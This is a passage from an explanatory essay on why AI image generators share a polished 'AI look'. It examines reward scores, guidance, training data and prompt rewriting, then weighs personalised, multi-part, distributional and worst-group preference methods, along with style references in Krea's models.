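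That comparison can miss differences in finish, because the researchers measured change in the descriptions. A glossy image of a lighthouse and a grainy one can get nearly the same 50-word description. The experiment is therefore evidence against scores being the main cause of repeated subjects, but it doesn't show whether they cause repeated finishes.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop that began with emotional faces. From the second round on, each image was generally very similar to the one before it. A loop can stabilize without producing the same kind of image as other loops, so this result is stronger evidence that the drift is fast than that the loops converge.

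### Causes that need no reward model

Most large generators learn from overlapping collections of web pictures, so imitation alone would give them some shared habits. Hintze and colleagues suspect that stock photographs and tourist pictures explain the lighthouses. They propose testing this by training on different collections, but have not done so.

A generator can also pick up a look by training on another generator's images. Lee and colleagues kept generated images out of Krea 2's initial training because they found that even a small proportion biased its output. Generated images are easier to learn than real ones, so they can affect a model more than their share of the training data would suggest. A look that began with one company's reward model could spread this way to another company's generator, even if the second company used no score.

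Scores can affect a model before preference fine-tuning starts, because developers also use them to filter training pictures. *The rise of opinionated models* quotes the team behind FLUX.1 Krea, who found that the LAION predictor was biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. This list overlaps heavily with the AI look. If a developer selects training pictures with such a predictor, the base model already has the bias, and comparing it with its tuned version will miss that part of the score's effect.

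But part of the look can appear without a reward model. Krea 2's developers did little aesthetic filtering, yet excessive saturation and texture problems were common in its early versions. Further training on a small set of hand-picked images helped correct them before any reward model was used.

Guidance, a standard technique for making a generator follow its prompt, narrows the output too. At each step, the network predicts a velocity once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

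v = v_without + w · (v_with − v_without)

Guidance exaggerates nothing at w = 1. The default in SDXL, which Hintze and colleagues used, is 7.5. Roughly, guidance takes the ratio by which a prompt makes one kind of image more common than another and raises it to the power w. Suppose a generator makes neon and noir streets equally often without a prompt, and 55 neon to 45 noir for "a street at night". At w = 7.5 the odds become (55/45)^7.5, or about 4.5 to 1, so 82% of the streets are neon. Preference fine-tuning on a 55:45 vote has the same effect at β = 0.13. Real sampling only approximates this formula, but guidance can make the more common style dominate without anyone's aesthetic judgement.

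The effects of reward training and guidance are hard to separate in finished products. Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2 on its rewards with guidance switched off, and its unguided images quickly became much more like guided ones. They also offer a distilled version, a faster model trained to match the original's output in fewer steps. The distillation includes guidance, so any narrowing that guidance causes is built into the faster model.

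Some sameness arises even earlier in the process. According to *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026), the early steps of generation, when the overall layout forms, follow much the same course whatever the starting noise. The paper says the basic causes of low diversity are poorly understood. FLUX.1 Dev, Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5 can evidently make more varied images than they do by default, since *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) presents a way to increase their variety by steering generation. On Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5, it does so with little loss of fit to the prompt.

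Users contribute to images looking alike when their prompts leave out details. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 people rated the creativity of pictures by artists, non-artists and a generator. The generator came close to the non-artists when the prompts had substantial human input, but came last when they had little. Creativity is not the same as variety, but the difference suggests that bare prompts are partly responsible for the sameness blamed on generators.

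A language model that fills in a prompt's missing details may do so in the same way for everybody. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports average similarities of 71% to 82% between different language models' answers to the same open-ended questions. Companies that use such models to expand prompts could therefore send nearly identical descriptions to different generators. The large influence of the describing model in Hintze and colleagues' loops fits this explanation.

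People also copy one another's prompts and settings. Zhou and colleagues describe communities that freely share customised models and workflows. But in their data, unusual subjects spread to more artists after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that made such sharing possible, so sharing may help people's images to diverge.

### Isolating the score's share

Scores cause part of the AI look in some generators, as the before-and-after tests of FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed. But those tests compare each generator only with an earlier version of itself, so they don't show that a common score makes different companies' generators more alike.

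An experiment that could show this would start from two base models, A and B, from different developers. Researchers would tune one copy of each on score 1 and another copy on score 2. They would keep the prompts, training length and guidance the same and use no prompt rewriting. If D is the average difference in style between two generators' images for the same prompt, then

effect of sharing a score = average of D(A₁, B₂) and D(A₂, B₁) − average of D(A₁, B₁) and D(A₂, B₂)

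Suppose pairs of untuned models differ by 0.60, pairs tuned on different scores by 0.50, and pairs tuned on the same score by 0.35. The shared score would then account for 0.15 of the convergence, and the other 0.10 would come from tuning in general or from biases common to both scores.

That last possibility means the choice of scores matters. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both favour attractive faces, so an experiment with those two would understate the effect of scores. It would help to train the two scores on judges with clearly different tastes, and to add copies tuned on a reward that ignores looks, such as one for accurate lettering. People should do some of the measuring, since classifiers pick up differences that viewers don't see. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) have people judge variety in one named attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples, in *Benchmarking Diversity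 in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*.

Krea (2026) has released a suitable base model, Krea 2 Raw, which it recommends for research on later training, along with a fast version called Turbo. Comparing the two would mix the effects of preference fine-tuning and distillation, so it would be better to start from Raw and fine-tune it. Krea 2 is also some evidence that popularity doesn't require a single look. Krea built it for a wide range of styles and reports that it ranks among the top ten generators on the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

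## Alternatives to one score for everyone

Krea 2 can produce many styles, but Lee and colleagues tuned it mainly with a single aesthetic score. They tried two kinds of reward model for this stage. One gave each image a Bradley–Terry score, while the other, a vision-language model, compared two images and predicted which one people would prefer. They chose the score because it offered the better balance of quality and compute. An alternative to a shared score therefore has to improve on a method that takes little compute and already works fairly well.

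### What a good default gets right

Users often leave the style to the generator. Lee and colleagues write that real prompts tend to be short, conversational and underspecified, unlike the detailed captions that generators are trained on. A generator given only "a street at night" has to choose a style, and for a new user it can base that choice only on what other people like.

Many improvements also please nearly everyone. Suppose one in five night-street pictures has melted windows, and all ten viewers rate those pictures 1. The neon street's average then falls from 6.8 to about 5.6. Fixing the windows restores the lost 1.2 points and requires no information about the viewers. Giving each viewer their preferred street adds another 1.5 points, so in this example fixing the shared fault helps almost as much as catering to individual taste.

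The rating studies allow a rougher estimate for real pictures. Suppose a program makes several candidate images and shows the viewer the one with the highest score. The expected gain over a random pick is proportional to the standard deviation of the part of the viewer's liking that the score captures. A perfect general score captures shared taste, and a perfect personal score captures private taste too. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then

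gain from the general score / gain from the personal score = √(1 − b₁)

where b₁ is Hönekopp's beholder index, the private share of taste.

| Kind of picture | b₁ | Share of the possible gain that a general score achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 0.36 | 80% |
| Everyday photographs (Brielmann and Pelli, with the corrected split) | 0.54 | 68% |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 0.74 | 51% |

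Even for abstract paintings, a perfect general score would achieve half of what a perfect personal score could. Real scores of both kinds are imperfect, and the general score's share is probably lower when all the candidates are competent pictures made for the same prompt. Still, a developer who knows nothing about a user does much better with a good general score than with none.

### Learning one person's taste

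A personal score can start from the general score and add a correction for the viewer. For the two night streets, one correction is enough:

personal score = general score + lean × darkness

Darkness is +1 for the dark street and −1 for the neon one, and their general scores are 6.2 and 6.8. A lean of 2.8 raises the first score to 9 and lowers the second to 4, which are the ratings of the three viewers who prefer the dark street. A lean of −1.2 lowers the first to 5 and raises the second to 8, the ratings of the other seven. The ten leans average zero, so they cancel out in the general score.

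Systems in practical use rely on many traits instead of one and usually learn them from data. They describe each user's preferences with a list of numbers called a vector.

In *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2025) feed such a vector to the generator. A vision-language model reads a few pairs of images, together with the user's choices, and condenses them into the vector. The generator receives the vector alongside the prompt, and DPO trains it on many users' choices at once. The implicit reward then depends on the user as well as the image:

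implicit reward of x for a user = β · ln(p_new(x, given the user) / p_base(x))

The PPD method won 76% of comparisons on average against its base model, Stable Cascade, with as few as four example choices from a new user. Some of that margin may come from the general benefits of preference fine-tuning. To measure how much knowing the user helps, researchers would have to compare PPD with a generator tuned on the same choices without the user vectors.

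*ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) asks each user to comment once on a small set of images, explaining what they like or dislike about each. A language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked visual attributes, which steer the generator whenever that person uses it. Comments take more effort than clicks, but they can separate features that a click lumps together. For example, someone might like a picture's grain but dislike its tilted horizon. The method works less well for people who can't say why they like a picture.

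The best evidence on how much personal scores improve on a general one comes from art. Maerten, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *LAPIS*, the collection of artworks that Higashi later analysed, to train and test models that predict an individual's ratings. Higashi found that learning from 100 of a person's ratings raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.123. The gain was much smaller for the students in Japan and China, whose tastes were more alike. Personalisation helps most where people disagree, so a developer who tests it on people with similar tastes will underestimate its value.

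Maerten and colleagues also recorded personal attributes of each rater. Removing some of these attributes made two existing predictors less accurate. Higashi, however, found that age, sex and declared interest in art had little connection with people's preferences. The attributes may help predict how generously someone rates, but not which pictures they prefer.

For generated images, *Personalize at Test Time* relies on data from Pick-a-Pic's heaviest users. These users provide enough data to test a personal score properly, but their results are weaker evidence of how well such a score would work for someone who has made only a few choices.

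Midjourney added personalisation to its image generator in 2024. Users choose between pairs of images, and the system builds a profile that changes the look of their later results. Midjourney explained that its generator otherwise fills the gaps in a prompt with the combined preferences of its community. Version 7, released in 2025, switched personalisation on by default and asked users to spend about five minutes rating images first. This makes it practical to collect individual preferences from ordinary customers, but the launch doesn't show how much their images improve.

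### How much a few choices can reveal

Critics of personalisation say that most people will never provide enough data. The answer depends on how consistent their choices are and how much people differ. Suppose that leans vary between people with variance V, and that each choice reveals a person's lean plus a random error with variance E. After k choices, the most accurate estimate gives that person's own choices a weight of

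k / (k + E/V)

and gives the remaining weight to the population's average. If E is ten times V, a person's own choices get 29% of the weight after 4 choices, 80% after 40 and 91% after 100. A personal score built this way has no sudden threshold. It starts as the general default and moves away from it as evidence builds up.

This calculation covers only one trait, and learning more traits takes more data. If everyone judges the same four pairs, there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. A method that works from four choices must therefore learn from other users which likes tend to go together, then use the newcomer's answers to estimate which of those users they resemble. This should work well for people with common tastes, but it will probably misjudge people whose taste resembles nobody's in the training data, who are also the people a general score serves worst.

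Developers can learn more about a viewer from each choice by showing pairs of images that divide people. A pair that splits people evenly provides one bit of information, while a pair on which 95% agree provides only about 0.29 bits. When training HPSv3, Ma and colleagues filtered out pairs on which people's verdicts were too uncertain, but those pairs may be among the most useful for learning one person's taste. Everyone will answer some of them at random, however, so developers would need repeated answers to find the ones that reliably divide people.

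### Privacy and the pull of past choices

A profile of someone's taste is personal data, though how much it reveals depends on the pictures. Higashi's results suggest that it is hard to infer a person's age or sex from their preferences in art. Choices between pictures of people could reveal more, such as whom the user finds attractive.

A detailed profile could also identify someone even if it doesn't include their name. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers have about 8.6 billion possible patterns, more than the number of people alive. Real answers are inconsistent and rarely split evenly, so matching two profiles to the same person would take more than 33 answers, but hundreds may be enough.

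Storing the profile on the user's device would reduce this risk. A readable profile, like ViPer's lists of attributes, would also let users see what the system has inferred. Krea offers business customers a mode called Zero Data Retention for its newer Krea 3 model. A company that promises to retain nothing can't store taste profiles, so users would have to supply one with each request.

A personal score can also confine viewers to their past taste, which is a harder objection because it applies even when the profile is accurate. Suppose a viewer chooses noir streets over neon ones 60% of the time, and a developer tunes the generator to that viewer's score. At β = 0.1, the formula for penalised training gives odds of (60/40)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, in favour of noir. The viewer now gets noir 98% of the time, despite having chosen neon 40% of the time. If the system then learns from the viewer's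 choices among those pictures, it collects little evidence about anything other than noir.

Personal scores narrow what each person sees instead of what the whole population sees. In the original example, the images become more varied across the ten viewers, because seven get neon and three get noir. But each viewer sees less variety than before, which is a poor fit for Hume's reader, whose favourite author changes from Ovid to Horace to Tacitus.

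Developers can reduce the problem with a stronger penalty, a reward for variety, or a rule that some images must fall outside the profile. Midjourney lets people keep several profiles, which helps someone who wants different styles for work and for pleasure. A profile shouldn't override a request. If someone who usually likes neon asks for a bleak, badly lit street, a personal score that ignores the prompt will fail the same way a general one does.

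### Scores with several parts

Another approach is to score an image on several qualities and let the weights differ between users. MPS, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, gives separate scores for aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt and overall preference. Xu and colleagues go much further with VisionReward. For each image, a vision-language model answers 61 yes-or-no questions, which belong to 18 narrower categories and five broad ones. The total score is

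R = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₆₁a₆₁

where each answer a is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each weight w is the number of points that a yes adds or takes away. The annotation behind it was extensive, with about 3 million answers for 48,000 images. The researchers then fitted the weights to 44,000 choices between pairs, taken from the ImageReward and HPSv2 datasets.

Anyone can inspect VisionReward's weights, which is an advantage over a network that produces one unexplained number. However, Xu and colleagues fitted only one set of weights, using pooled choices, so the published version is still a single score for everyone. A developer could fit new weights for each user, but four choices, or even 40, can't determine 61 separate weights. Adjusting only the five broad categories would be more realistic.

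Personal weights also work only if the questions describe the image without judging it. If the question is whether a street is bright, neon lovers can give it a weight of +2 and noir lovers a weight of −2. But suppose the question is whether the lighting is good, and annotators have learned to answer yes for the neon street and no for the dark one. Their idea of good lighting is then built into the answers, whatever weights people choose. A noir lover would have to put a negative weight on good lighting, which would also reward a badly exposed snapshot.

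VisionReward also has a video version, whose questions include both kinds. One is whether the camera is stable, and a viewer who likes handheld footage could give stability a negative weight. Another is whether the smoothness of an object's movement is good. A third is whether the details are "relatively refined", a test that a deliberately rough animation would fail. Xu and colleagues trained their annotators to judge such questions by a common standard, which untrained viewers may not share.

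Dividing a score into parts does not reliably make it more accurate either. On HPSv2's test set, MPS matched people's choices 83.5% of the time and VisionReward 81.7%, close to HPSv2's own result. On pairs made by SDXL alone, with ties left out, MPS was right 50.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and VisionReward did only slightly better than PickScore. MPS also handled anti-aesthetic prompts worse than PickScore, which is not divided into parts.

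The category scores are more useful for choosing training pairs. Xu and colleagues checked 10,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic and found that the preferred images differed systematically from the rejected ones in several of the 18 narrower categories. A version of SDXL trained on Pick-a-Pic with DPO showed similar biases. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed training only on pairs in which one image scores at least as high as the other in every broad category.

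An image that is at least as good as another in all five categories can't lose to it under any set of non-negative weights, so people who weigh detail, composition and the rest differently would all accept that ranking. The rule was meant to reduce bias, but it also comes close to training only on shared taste and leaving out the trade-offs people disagree about.

However, the rule can discard many pairs. If the five categories were independent and each equally likely to favour either image, only 1 pair in 16 would pass. Real qualities tend to go together, so more pairs would pass in practice, but the rule still discards any pair in which one image has finer detail and the other a better composition. It also doesn't protect people who want the opposite of what a category rewards. For example, if a deliberately rough sketch lost to a refined one in every category, the pair would pass the filter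 and the generator would learn to avoid rough sketches.

### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy for the hidden disagreements they had analysed. Their distributional preference learning predicts a range of possible values for each option instead of a single value. In the simplest version, each option has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

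where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a point. A large σ makes the outcome of a comparison harder to predict.

The model can learn σ from ordinary choices, as long as people compare each kind of image with a variety of others. Take two images with a mean of 0, one with σ = 1 and the other, which divides people, with σ = 3. Against an image with a mean of 1 and σ = 1, the first wins 24% of the time and the divisive one 38%. Against an image with a mean of −1 and σ = 1, they win 76% and 62%. The divisive image thus beats stronger images more often than the first does, and loses to weaker ones more often. But an image that confuses people, so that they choose almost at random, produces a similar pattern. The developer can therefore tell from a large σ that people's choices vary, but not whether the cause is personal taste or noise.

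How the developer uses the warning matters more. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that their method made a language model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make it produce harmful answers. The model was more cautious because training favoured answers whose value was high even near the bottom of the predicted range, which is sensible when a bad outcome is dangerous.

For pictures, the same caution would favour blandness. Suppose the night-street example also includes a conventional street at dusk, which all ten viewers rate 6. A cautious rule might compare each picture's second-lowest rating, which is 4 for the neon street, 5 for the dark one and 6 for the dusk one. It would choose the dusk street, although every viewer likes one of the others much more. It would be better to use the range to identify that the neon and dark streets both divide people, and then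 show both or ask the user to choose.

### Protecting the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for language models that first sorts people into groups with similar preferences. The method starts with a rough reward model for each group, assigns each person to the group whose model best explains that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains the language model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off.

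The results for the night streets depend on whether the generator can mix its outputs:

| What the generator makes | Rating by the seven | Rating by the three | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neon every time | 8 | 4 | 6.8 |
| Dark every time | 5 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Dusk every time | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Neon half the time, dark half the time | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Each viewer's favourite | 8 | 9 | 8.3 |

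If a generator must always make the same picture, dusk is the best choice for the worst-served group. A generator that can vary its output does better for that group by alternating between neon and dark, which gives both groups an average of 6.5. Compared with always making neon, alternating lowers the overall average by 0.3 points but raises the minority's average by 2.5.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that in their experiments with language models, the win rate rose by more than 16% on average over conventional training, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without harming the majority. The groups in those experiments had clearly different preferences. Tastes in pictures may not divide so neatly, since Higashi found that preferences for abstract and figurative art varied continuously. If so, any border between groups would be partly arbitrary, and the number of groups would affect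 the result.

The method can also give a few people too much influence. Suppose an eleventh viewer forms a separate group and rates neon 1, dark 2 and dusk 3. This viewer is the worst off whatever the generator makes, so it would be trained to satisfy that person alone and would produce dusk every time. The viewer may have a rare taste or may be a harsh rater. Developers would have to correct for differences in how people use the scale and set a minimum group size before applying the method.

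Group-aware training also needs a record of which choices came from the same person, which many datasets lack. If a user's group is known, the generator can produce that group's favourite instead of a compromise. The worst-served rule is most useful when the user's group is unknown, or when many people will see the same picture, such as a station poster.

### Declaring a taste

A developer can also choose one taste openly and let people who dislike it use something else. Krea and Black Forest Labs did this with FLUX.1 Krea, released on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*. The team imagined one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who loves minimalist drawings. They argued that a generator could easily learn either user's taste from that user's judgements, but one trained on both users' judgements would lean too weakly towards either taste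 to please anyone.

We can check this argument with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose half the annotators choose the fashion photograph over the drawing 95% of the time, and the other half choose the drawing just as often. The pooled choices split 50:50, so the two styles get equal scores. Suppose also that both groups prefer the sharper of two images 70% of the time. The sharper image then scores higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. Pooling cancels the groups' opposing preferences and keeps the shared ones. Training would then push both styles towards sharpness and any other qualities both groups prefer, which could help explain why tuned images look polished but impersonal.

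The example is weaker evidence when the prompt names the medium. Fashion photography and minimalist drawing are different categories in Walton's sense, and a reward model that reads the prompt can learn to judge each by its own standards. A user who asks for a drawing won't be shown a photograph. The argument applies best to prompts that leave the style open, and to differences within one medium, such as how much grain or contrast a photograph should have.

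Black Forest Labs reported that FLUX.1 Krea outperformed earlier open generators in human preference tests and matched FLUX1.1 [pro], one of its closed models. Although the company was promoting its product, if the result is right, a generator can be built around a declared taste and still be broadly popular. But such tests pool people's votes, so they don't show whether the model served viewers with unusual tastes any better.

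The company also used "opinionated" to mean that the generator offers "pleasant surprises in the form of diverse, visually interesting images". This is unexpected, because a generator with a narrow taste usually produces less diverse images. FLUX.1 Krea might be more varied than its predecessors because it avoids their shared habits, but a preference test can't show whether it is.

Learning a declared taste takes less data than learning a universal one, because judges with similar tastes contradict one another less. Declaring the taste also makes the choice of judges visible, which is fairer than presenting a few volunteers' preferences as everyone's. Bourdieu's objection still applies, since the people who can afford to build a generator decide whose taste it has, and the three viewers who like noir benefit only if somebody builds one for them.

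A group of noir enthusiasts could do some of the work of adapting a generator themselves. Krea describes Krea 2 Raw, the version without later tuning, as a suitable base for training LoRAs, small add-ons that adapt a generator to a user's own pictures. It recommends training the add-on with Raw and then running it with the faster Turbo version. The group would need a collection of pictures and some technical skill, but not a reward model.

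Krea's later work gives some support to the claim that tastes conflict. While developing Krea 2, Lee and colleagues tuned separate copies of the generator on small, hand-picked sets of images for particular visual domains, then merged the copies into one general-purpose model. Merging helped less in the later stages of training because the improvements began to conflict. Lee and colleagues don't say whether the conflicts involved taste or skills such as rendering text.

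For its next generator, the team is considering keeping the specialist models separate for longer. It would use several of them to guide a single student model instead of merging them by averaging their internal settings. Lee and colleagues say this works for image generators in their own tests, but they have not yet published the results.

### Letting the user supply the style

With Krea 2, Krea moved away from setting one taste for everyone. It says it wants its tools to be "unopinionated", and it put as much effort into a system for transferring styles as into the generator. A user can give the system one reference image or mix several, and chooses how strongly each influences the result. Another control sets how much the images in a batch vary in palette, detail and style.

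A reference image lets the user make part of the decision about style, instead of leaving it all to the aesthetic score. A user who likes film noir can supply a film still and get a dark, grainy street without first rating hundreds of pictures. The company doesn't have to infer a lasting profile, and the user can switch to a watercolour for the next request. A reference image can also show details that are hard to describe, such as the exact softness of a shadow.

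The main technical difficulty is separating style from content. Given a film still of a man under a lamp, the system may put a man or a lamp into every picture it makes. Lee and colleagues call this leakage one of the most common failures. Training pictures are also scarce. For ordinary image editing, developers can take matching before-and-after frames from videos, but no comparable source shows the same scene in two artistic styles. The team therefore devised a form of training that doesn't need labelled examples, then refined the results with preference data. They don't report how often leakage still happens.

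Style references help only people who know what they want and have a picture of it. Everyone else gets the default, since even a company that wants to be unopinionated has to fill in what users leave out. Krea 2's default reflects the preferences of Krea's own annotators. The last round of training on pairs used only judgements that Lee and colleagues collected in house, from people who knew the model's strengths and quirks.

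A developer can at least offer versions with different amounts of the usual finish, so that users who find it too glossy can choose one with less. Cloudflare's *Krea 2 Large* says that the larger version of the generator has "softer post-training" than the medium one and that its output is rawer and more flexible, with particular strength in motion blur, grain and other unpolished looks. The large version is also more than twice the size of the medium one, so the lighter tuning may not be the only reason for the difference.

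Krea announced that it has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its app and made Krea 3 the default image model. Krea 3 lacked style references at that point, and requests that used them received a "coming soon" message. *Krea 3*, a sponsored article from October by May (2026), lists style references among the model's features.

Krea 3 is mainly for editing existing pictures. Krea says a user can draw a box around part of an image, describe the change, and keep everything outside the box as it was. A photographer who replaces a shop sign in a photo of a dark street can therefore keep the darkness and grain in the rest of the photo, even if they would lower its aesthetic score. The model still determines how the new sign looks, but the surrounding photo gives it much better evidence of the user's taste than a short prompt.
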